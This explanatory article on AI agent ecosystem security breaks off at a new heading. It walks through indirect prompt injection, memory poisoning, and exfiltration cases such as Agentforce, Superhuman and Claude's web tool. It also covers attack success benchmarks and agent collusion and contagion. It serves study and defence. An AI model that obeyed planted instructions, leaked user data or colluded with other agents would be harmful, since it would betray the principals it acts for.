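# Security of AI agent ecosystems: provenance, subversion and collusion

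## What is an agent ecosystem, and why is its security a problem of its own?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a software loop. Given a goal, the model writes out a next step, acts through a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result and repeats until the task ends. An agent ecosystem consists of many such agents, often with different owners, and the tools, memory and infrastructure through which they affect one another. Each agent acts for a person, group or organisation, commonly called its "principal", as in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Security here means that an agent keeps serving its principal even though strangers and their agents write much of what it reads.

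### Inside one agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as three steps, which are plan, act and observe. Ordinary software around the model runs the loop. The harness turns the model's text into actions and the outcome of each action back into text for the next round. It can also pause for a person to approve a step. The scaffold supplies the particular tools and services, including memory. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for text that would count as planning if a person had written it, and they don't imply understanding or intent.

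A tool is any program the agent can call, such as a calendar, a company database or a bank transfer service. Memory is text that the agent stores in one run and reads back in another, so a web page it read in March can still affect what it does in June. Some agents, called orchestrators, split a task and assign the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. These may be copies of the same model, each with its own working text.

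Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues count any channel as a link between agents, including a file that one writes and another reads. This definition affects how common agent ecosystems appear to be. When they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected their agents on purpose, except in coding products whose agents start worker agents for parallel sub-tasks. Employees' agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' agents had begun using companies' customer services.

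### Two kinds of protocol

Two open standards now cover most of the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how an agent connects to a tool. Developers previously often wrote a separate connector for each pairing of application and data source. Under MCP, a host application contains the model and opens one client for each server, which offers tools, data or ready-made prompts. The server describes each tool in plain language, and the host passes these descriptions to the model. When the model's output selects a tool, the host calls it through the client and adds the result to the conversation.

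The design makes the host responsible for most of the protection. The host keeps the full conversation, gives each server only the context it needs, and handles the user's consent. These rules mainly govern what is sent to the tools, but the tools' descriptions and results enter the same text as the user's request. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, concluded in May 2026 that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed, and that its loose specification left implementers unsure what safe use requires.

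Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for connecting one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent reads the card and sends a task. This is delegation, which means passing on work with some authority to act. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version, in March 2026, added cryptographically signed cards, and more than 150 organisations back the standard. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts the project, so its account is partly promotion, but it lists specific uses. Huawei, for example, has adopted A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps.

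The A2A Project's documentation gives an example of the protocols working together, in which a user reaches agent A, agent A reaches agent B over A2A, and agent B reaches its tools over MCP. According to the same documentation, credentials usually travel in the headers of the web request, separately from the messages themselves. A signed card is a simple form of attestation, a signed statement that others can check. It can establish who issued the card, but not whether what the agent sends afterwards is true or whether the agent's own principal would approve of it.

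### One booking, followed across its boundaries

Suppose a traveller asks her agent to book two nights near a conference. Her agent finds the dates and hands the hotel search to a travel company's agent, which consults a hotel database that other companies' agents also use. Her agent then pays for the room. Text or authority crosses a boundary at every step.

| Step | Text that crosses | Authority that crosses |
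|---|---|---|
| The traveller instructs her agent | Her request | Use of her calendar, email and payment card |
| Her agent looks up the conference | A web page by someone she has never met | None |
| Her agent consults its memory | Notes from earlier tasks, with whatever those tasks brought in | None |
| Her agent chooses a travel company | The company's agent card | None |
| Her agent delegates the search | A summary of her request, her name and dates | Permission to reserve a room up to a set price |
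| The company's agent queries the database | Tool descriptions, and listings that the hotels wrote | The company's own login to the database |
| The offer returns and her agent pays | The company's summary of a hotel's listing | A charge on her card |
| Her agent saves a note for next time | Part of the offer, now in memory | None until a later task uses the note |

In this table, text and authority follow different routes. The hotel that wrote the listing has no access to the traveller's card, but after two handoffs its text reaches an agent that does. No party sees the whole chain. The database operator sees a login from the travel company and may learn nothing about the traveller, while the traveller sees her request and the charge.

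Such a chain can fail without any attacker. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an office chatbot passes a trip request to a booking agent in plain prose and leaves out the departure city. The booking agent relies on its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of 197 works, make the general point that a run can become unsafe even when every exchange is valid on its own, if a summary or handoff drops the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs. An attacker can also exploit this loss of information.

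### One channel for data and instructions

All the text in the booking, including the traveller's request and the hotel's listing, reaches a model in the same form. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and joins them into one sequence. The model then computes what is likely to come next.

Older software had a related weakness and largely overcame it. For decades attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless websites ran them, an attack called SQL injection. The fix was a kind of query in which the database engine can never interpret the user's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix can be applied to language models, because they have no internal division between data and instructions to enforce. Developers can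 train a model to favour its principal's instructions, and they can mark outside text as data, but the model still lacks that division. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. David C's example is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text that instructs the recruiter's system to approve it. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this weakness completely.

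He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

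Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. He attributed the problem to the compiler having to serve "two masters". It held authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

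The travel company's agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it takes requests from outsiders and acts with the company's login. David C argues that the compiler could be repaired but a language model cannot, because the model cannot reliably tell apart text from the different parties it serves. His argument does not establish how much the software around the model can compensate for this, and he recommends safeguards that constrain the agent's actions whatever the model outputs. With several agents, the same problem arises at each handoff. An agent that lacks permission for an action can ask one that has it. Reid and colleagues observe that the second agent will tend to treat the request as sanctioned, since developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

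### Where an adversary can stand

Yang and colleagues sort adversaries into four positions by where their influence begins. An outside adversary controls content or services beyond the system, like a hotel that puts instructions in its listing. An ordinary user abuses a legitimate account, as when a customer of the travel company tries to get other customers' bookings out of its agent. A member adversary controls one or more of the participating agents, either as the rightful operator or after taking an agent over. An infrastructure adversary controls a component that several agents share, such as the store that holds their joint memory, the router that carries their messages, or the monitoring system meant to detect the other three kinds of adversary.

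How the hotel database is classified depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It is an outside service to the traveller but infrastructure to the dozen travel companies whose agents rely on it, and someone who controlled it could reach all of them at once.

An adversary's powers depend on more than its position. Two people who each control a member agent may differ in whether they can alter messages, change the routing or write to shared memory, so Yang and colleagues want a threat model to state those powers as well as the property being protected. Adversaries can also change position, as when an outsider takes over the travel company's agent with planted text and gains much of the power a member adversary has. Many experiments keep membership and permissions fixed throughout a run, while real systems may start new agents, reroute messages and revoke permissions partway through.

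### Safe parts, unsafe whole

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that securing each agent separately would fail because security in these systems is non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can make up an unsafe system. Some of what needs protecting exists only between agents. If three agents recommend the same hotel, their agreement adds weight to the recommendation only if they reached it independently, and testing any one of them cannot show whether they did. Securing the whole system is also difficult in practice because no single organisation can inspect or stop every agent in a chain that runs through several organisations.

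Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deliberately describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that have not yet been widely observed. Yang and colleagues caution that a failure inside a multi-agent system does not prove that interaction between agents caused it, because the same planted text might have worked on one agent alone. To find out, an experimenter has to remove the link between the agents and see whether the failure persists.

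### Subversion, collusion and provenance

Subversion means making an agent serve someone other than its principal. An attacker can do this through prompt injection, a false entry in the agent's memory, or a tool designed to mislead it.

Collusion is coordination between agents that harms their principals or third parties and breaks the rules of the setting. Two of the traveller's own agents that agree on one hotel are doing their job. Rival hotels' pricing agents are colluding if they keep rates high together in a market whose rules prohibit it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats collusion as undesirable cooperation and observes that it may get worse as agents become more capable, whereas better communication should reduce simple failures to coordinate.

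Provenance is the record of where a piece of data, an instruction or an action came from and what it passed through. It is built from the execution trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes how to arrange a trace as a provenance graph, whose edges show how items are related, such as whether one derived from or caused another. The survey distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. For example, a line in a hotel's listing may have caused an agent to book the hotel without giving any good reason to do so, and a record that shows only the influence cannot be used to justify the choice.

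Explaining a harmful outcome can involve all three ideas. A subverted agent may influence other agents because they already deal with it. Colluding agents may need no outside attacker, since each can be following its own principal's goal. Subversion, collusion and coincidence can look the same to someone who sees only the result, such as a run of overpriced bookings. Telling them apart requires provenance, which can show whether the choice goes back to a stranger's text, an exchange between the agents, or a public price list that each had read separately. But Yang and colleagues point out that even a complete trace can show where harm travelled without establishing which interaction caused it, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that some coordination may be indistinguishable from harmless traffic even to an observer who reads every message.

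## How can content that an agent reads turn it against its user?

A hotel listing can mislead a traveller's agent by exaggerating the view, just as it would mislead a human reader. It can also contain instructions for the agent, such as to send the traveller's details somewhere else. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instructions are in material the agent fetches. In direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override its developer's rules. Indirect injection is more dangerous to an agent's user, who may only have asked for a summary.

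In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic describes any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises one of them.

### The routes in

Web pages and documents are the most familiar route for these attacks. People can't reliably spot an attack by looking at the page, because an attacker can hide text from them that a model can still read. Willison (2026), a programmer who helped to popularise the term prompt injection, keeps a public log of such cases. One entry describes how the security team at Brave, a browser company, took a screenshot containing text too faint for people to see and got Perplexity's Comet browser to follow it.

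Tool results are a second route, even when the tool works correctly. The hotel database, for example, returns exactly what the hotel wrote. In an August 2025 case from Willison's log, the security firm Zenity Labs sent a support email that a company's software automatically turned into a ticket for its developers. When a developer asked the coding agent Cursor to look at the ticket, the agent would at least sometimes send a secret credential to the email's sender. Cursor's makers called this a known issue and advised users to connect only servers that read trusted content. That advice is hard to follow for a ticket system meant to collect messages from customers.

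Tool descriptions enter the model's context before it calls any tool, so a hostile description can influence tasks that never use that tool. Users seldom read these descriptions, and a server's owner can change them after the user has approved the connection. Injections can also spread from one agent to another through messages.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and stresses that an attack can move from one of these routes to another. Text from a tool can change an agent's decision, the decision can change what the agent stores, and the stored text can trigger an unauthorised action much later. Most of the experiments reviewed covered attacks on a single agent through prompts, memory and tools, and fewer followed an attack over a long period.

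### Poisoned memory

An ordinary injection stops working when the conversation ends, but planted text that the agent saves to memory can affect later sessions. Microsoft (2026) defines memory poisoning as an outsider injecting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, which the assistant then treats as the user's own preferences. Even a false fact can be enough. A note that the traveller always prefers one hotel chain contains no command for a filter to catch, but it will still affect every booking she makes.

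The attack works only if the agent stores the entry and the entry then changes what the agent does. The best-known experiment, MINJA, measured both. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that the attack required only an ordinary user's access. The attack got entries stored more than 95% of the time and reached its final goal more than 70% of the time. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all small and now old, and a later study of agents for health records noted that the conditions were idealised. In later experiments on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, it was difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory files through outside content.

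Delay also makes poisoning hard to investigate, because the conversation where the harm occurs may contain nothing suspicious except a preference the user doesn't remember stating.

### What public cases exposed

Willison's log includes three cases in which both the exposure and the repair are public.

In September 2025 Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Its researchers used a public web form to submit a sales enquiry containing instructions for the agent. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, it leaked the email addresses of other prospective customers. Salesforce had a list of sites the interface could connect to, but one domain on it had expired and the researchers had bought it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agents from generating links to untrusted domains.

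In January 2026 researchers showed that an email could make the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, send out the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail. The attack again worked because the list of permitted sites included one where outsiders can collect data. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

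In the third case, from July 2026, an attack got around a defence that Anthropic had built into Claude's web tool. The tool could not open addresses that the model had composed itself, which blocks the simplest way of sending private data out. Ayush Paul found that the tool would still follow links in pages it had already fetched, and used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of past conversations. Anthropic replied that it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

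Four more disclosures came within about ten days that month. They have different causes, although Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents them as a single flaw. Only one, in which text in an email reached an agent's memory, is prompt injection in the strict sense. In another, Manifold Security found that any other extension installed in the browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome started certain built-in tasks on a click without checking that a person had made it. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking. A third team worked with poisoned model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so the fault was there before the agent read anything. The fourth disclosure surveyed the connectors that link agents to outside services and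 how those connectors change.

A model that perfectly ignored planted instructions would still have been vulnerable to the forged click. The browser case and prompt injection are both examples of Hardy's confused deputy. Someone without access to the mailbox used the authority of a program that had access.

### Attempts, detections and harm

All of these cases come from researchers who were looking for flaws. There is less evidence about real attackers, and the available counts measure different things.

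*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. This is evidence of intent and investment, but the report gives no number of victims. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection first in its latest list of risks for language-model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) contrasts that ranking with the limited number of incidents.

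According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic and found more than 50 distinct attempts to plant entries in assistants' memories. The attempts came from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft called the practice "AI recommendation poisoning". The count includes only detected attempts and does not show how many assistants stored the text or how many people then received a slanted recommendation.

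A serious flaw can also cause no known harm. EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an email to extract data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed it and knew of no customer who had lost data. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives an average cost of $5.89 million per prompt-injection breach, which it attributes to IBM, but the average does not show how many breaches there were.

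Actual harm is probably somewhat greater than known harm, because a user who receives a correct summary has no reason to suspect that the agent also leaked their mailbox. Still, the public evidence that attackers have opportunities and growing interest is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of losses.

### Defences that act on the model

Developers have two main ways to make the model itself harder to hijack. One is to train it to rank instructions by source. The software labels each piece of text with its origin, typically the developer, the user or a tool. Developers then train the model on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, rewarding it for obeying the higher-ranked source. Tool results rank lowest, so the model should treat a command inside a web page as information about the page.

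The ranking is a learned tendency, and it has to allow exceptions. If the traveller asks her agent to follow the check-in instructions in the hotel's email, she wants it to obey text written by a stranger. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the task she set, and an attacker will try to make a harmful instruction look as if it does.

To produce enough training examples, OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes its training as self-play, in which systems improve by competing against each other. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research from November in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of recorded attacks may be mostly one attack repeated, so its size can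 be a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

The other defence is an input filter, a separate classifier that inspects text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, check tool results and flag whatever looks like an injected instruction. In Claude Code, the default "auto mode" adds a second classifier that checks the actions the model proposes and blocks dangerous ones. An attack then has to get past both classifiers, but the second helps less if they tend to miss the same attacks. Both might miss an attack that looks like routine work.

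In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had claimed attack success rates near zero.

Anthropic accepts the criticism of fixed tests, citing that paper to warn that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It now also tests with attackers that refine their attempts. But it argues that such tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try hundreds of times. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they face, and each failure raises the chance that someone notices. This argument is reasonable for a company's private system but less reassuring for commercial agents, because an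 attacker can rehearse on his own copy without the intended victim seeing the failures.

### Measured rates in late 2026

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Many of the attacks come from public competitions. In one three-week competition, 464 participants made more than 240,000 attempts on 13 models, and over 8,000 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

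Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition with developers and government institutes, turns such attacks into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases when the attacker had one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at fifteen attempts, 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without filters specific to prompt injection. Anthropic chose which results to publish, and it left out models that the competition's participants had targeted directly, since attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse than the rest.

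The rates behind the average differ widely by kind of work. Given fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools.

OpenAI reports its results per attempt. For GPT-5.6 in August, TechRepublic gives failure rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks on the Sol version and 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks across three versions. In October, according to Cross, OpenAI put the newer GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, which are failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The indirect rate, which is the one that matters for an agent reading a stranger's text, has fallen proportionally much less than the direct rate. These percentages come from OpenAI's own test environments and can't be compared with Gray Swan's.

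Scores also go out of date quickly as benchmarks are revised and new models are released. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% at fifteen attempts on the benchmark's earlier version. On the September version, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model had a rate of 4.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the newer model is in some circumstances more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1.

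### Why a low rate can still be a high risk

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, and in published figures repetition helps the attacker less than independence would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Independence would predict about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reports 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, a level that eight independent attempts would have reached.

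The main reason is that targets differ. Suppose an attack works every time in one setting out of a hundred and never in the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but repeating it in a setting where it fails gains the attacker nothing. Many attempts are also near copies of each other, as Zorz observes, so a second attempt adds little to the first.

Anthropic's test of coding agents shows this. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and had already trained on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. The last column below, calculated from the per-attempt rate, shows how many scenarios Shade would have broken if every attempt had been independent and every scenario equally hard.

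| Model, reasoning before it acts | Input filter | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, of 40 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.3% | 7 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |

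In every row, the attacker broke fewer scenarios than it would have if attempts succeeded independently, so successes clustered in the easier scenarios. The filter cut the attack success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but an attacker who kept trying could still break 18 of the 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 has the best score on Gray Swan's benchmark of collected attacks but the worst here, so a buyer who saw only one of the two tests could draw the wrong conclusion.

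Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure improves the next attempt. When thousands of people use the same model, an attack that works on one of them will probably work on many others. The average number of victims may be the same as if each attempt succeeded or failed independently, but the losses happen together.

### Can developers train the flaw away?

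The optimistic case rests on how quickly attack success rates have fallen. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. No attack succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software, so The Decoder suggested that the problem might be solved in that setting. If each generation keeps lowering the rate and filters lower it further, attacks could become too unreliable to be worth the effort, much as spam filters have made most spam unprofitable without eliminating it.

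Sceptics deny that a low rate of successful attacks is the right goal. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%. David C argues that a language model has no internal division between data and instructions, which is a reason to expect that some attacks will always succeed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

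A test that records no successful attacks is weak evidence that an agent can resist them. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, then designed an attack for that product and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. Even if all 720 runs in the firm's test were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If the ten runs of each scenario effectively count as one trial, the limit is nearer 4%. Neither limit covers an attack unlike those in the test. Rehberger's attack used a page that did not tell the model to do anything harmful, so there was no hostile instruction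 for the model to rank below the user's.

The browser result has a similar weakness because, at least in the September card, the attacks came from testing the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks still succeed on newer models without additional safeguards. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, published in November, is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but if its claim is right, the other benchmarks recorded no successful attacks on that model because of which attacks they included. Baek and colleagues also found few studies that had tested defences against attackers who adapt.

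The two sides are partly answering different questions. Training and filters have made known attacks succeed less often, and one failure in every few thousand attempts may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check. But the same rate gives a determined attacker a reasonable chance against an agent with a payment card and a full mailbox, and nothing published so far suggests that training alone will bring the rate to zero. Willison prefers to assume that some injections will succeed and to remove the agent's means of sending data out, which is also how Salesforce and Anthropic repaired their products.

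## Why can agents that are safe alone fail together?

Some failures in a group of agents could also happen to an agent working alone. For example, a hotel listing that hijacks a traveller's booking agent might have done so just as easily if no other agent existed. If so, the fix belongs in that agent. Other failures depend on the connections between agents, so testing each agent separately will miss them.

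### Four ways interaction can matter

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure.

In an inherited failure, interaction between agents makes no important difference. The listing would have hijacked the traveller's agent even if that agent had searched the hotel database itself.

An amplified failure could happen to a single agent, but interaction makes it more likely, longer-lasting or more harmful. If the travel company's agent copies the hotel's hidden instruction into notes it shares with every customer's agent, the instruction can hijack hundreds of agents instead of one.

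Some failures appear only when agents or steps combine. Suppose one hotel agent may tell callers the room for a given booking number, and another may tell them the guest's name. Each answer is harmless alone, but a caller who asks both agents about the same booking learns which room that guest is staying in. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment that isolated this kind of effect by testing the fragments of a malicious prompt separately and then together.

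The last kind concerns properties that exist only between agents, such as collusion or the soundness of a group's vote. A classical result in fault-tolerant computing guarantees a sound joint decision as long as fewer than a third of the members are malicious. In a group of seven, the guarantee covers two malicious members but not three. Testing one agent can't measure the soundness of a vote, because a vote involves several agents.

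To tell the first three apart, an experimenter can remove the link between the agents and run the attack again. An inherited failure persists at about the same rate, an amplified one shrinks, and one created by combination disappears. For a vote or a coalition, removing the link leaves nothing to measure, so the experimenter has to keep the group and vary the relation between its agents, for example by changing who can message whom.

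### How harmful content spreads

The best-known model of spread, in *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), borrows the mathematics of epidemics. The researchers simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. In each round, the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair asked a question about an image from its memory, and the other answered and stored the image. The researchers gave a single agent an image designed to make the model produce harmful output. Within 27 to 31 rounds, almost every agent was producing harmful output.

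Let c be the share of agents that carry the harmful image. The infection rate β is the chance that a carrier asking a question infects a partner who is not yet a carrier. The recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, which happens when newer images push it out of memory. The share then changes over time as

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. A pair has an infected asker and an uninfected answerer with probability c(1 − c), and there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term counts recoveries. While c is small, the share of carriers grows at a rate of about β/2 − γ, so the infection dies out if β is at most 2γ. If β is greater than 2γ, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, whatever its starting value.

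Above the threshold, a large population offers little protection, because infections grow exponentially at first. If every contact infects and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

The threshold also shows how two weak defences can succeed together. Suppose 1,000 travellers' agents exchange recommendations, with invented values of β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1. A message filter would halve β, and clearing memory more often would double γ. According to the equation, neither defence would stop the spread alone, but both together would.

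| Defence | β | γ | Early course | Carriers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.1 | Doubles every 3.5 rounds | 667 |
| Filter only | 0.3 | 0.1 | Doubles every 14 rounds | 333 |
| Clearing only | 0.6 | 0.2 | Doubles every 7 rounds | 333 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.2 | Halves every 14 rounds | 0 |

Either defence alone leaves a third of the agents infected, although the filter gives people more time to react. Using both ends the outbreak, even though the filter still misses half of what it should catch. An imperfect filter is a poor defence for one agent facing a persistent attacker, and it does nothing for the first agents hit, but it can be enough to stop an epidemic.

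Gu and colleagues found no practical defence that met the condition. Their simulation was also unusually favourable to the attack, because every agent ran the same model and met partners at random. Later studies changed some of these assumptions.

### Network shape

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) replaced random mixing with fixed networks. Their agents played a naming game, in which pairs repeatedly choose between two words and score when they match. Once the population had settled on one word, the researchers committed some agents to using the other word permanently. They then looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

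The share of committed agents needed to tip a network depended heavily on their positions. In a network of 10,000 agents where a few had far more links than the rest, the median share was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were scattered at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. For most of the models, a network was easier to tip than a population where any agent could meet any other, so estimates based on random mixing can overstate how robust a system is.

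These simulations used choice probabilities extracted from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and a preference between two words is only a stand-in for harmful behaviour. The thresholds also assume a fixed population, so a threshold of 16% offers little protection if an attacker can easily add enough agents to reach it.

Cutting links between agents also makes it harder for them to correct each other. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) calculate when a network can be both accurate and resistant to spreading errors. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, each agent needs to compare its answer with 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time.

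An error multiplies when each mistaken agent misleads more than one other on average. If every agent has k neighbours, that average is qτk, where τ is the expected number of times a mistaken agent exposes each neighbour to the error and q is the chance that an exposed neighbour adopts it. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, the average stays below one for up to 24 neighbours, so the workable range is 16 to 24. If q doubles, the upper limit falls to 12, which is below the minimum of 16, so no network can meet both requirements.

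Sparse networks are safer in this model only if extra links bring extra messages. If each agent instead has a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours, adding links reduces the number sent along each one, and the density of the network no longer affects the threshold.

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of grok-4.3. They planted a false claim in one copy and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average rose from 0.667 with two neighbours to 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five, so a third of the exposed neighbours accepted the claim each time. The setup largely determined that proportion, because each agent received a reliability score for its own source and one for its neighbour's report, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. Two of the six private sources scored lower than the neighbour's report. The experiment confirms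 that more links mean more exposure, but it can't show how readily agents accept each other's mistakes without these scores.

### Spread through memory

In Gu and colleagues' model, agents recover because old images drop out of a small private album. A permanent memory that several agents share keeps its old entries, so the recovery rate γ could be close to zero unless someone cleans the memory.

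*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways one agent's toxic output persists. It can remain in the conversation history, which later agents read at every turn. It can also pass into a running summary that keeps its slant, an effect the paper calls "memory laundering". A filter that searches for the original wording could miss the summary.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) found that text planted by an attacker reached later tasks in all five memory systems it tested, but to very different degrees. In Mem0, 60.75% of attempts to store the text succeeded. The paper treats Mem0 as an exception and suggests that it may discard some of the planted text when it uses a language model to extract facts from a session. Filling the memory with ordinary sessions first did not reliably protect it. This weakened the attack most in Letta, but the attack remained strong in three other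 systems, including Mem0.

These tests followed text from one task to the next but didn't measure how many agents a shared store would affect. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues that shared memory also makes a compromise much harder to undo than in a single-agent system.

### Authority passed on without its limits

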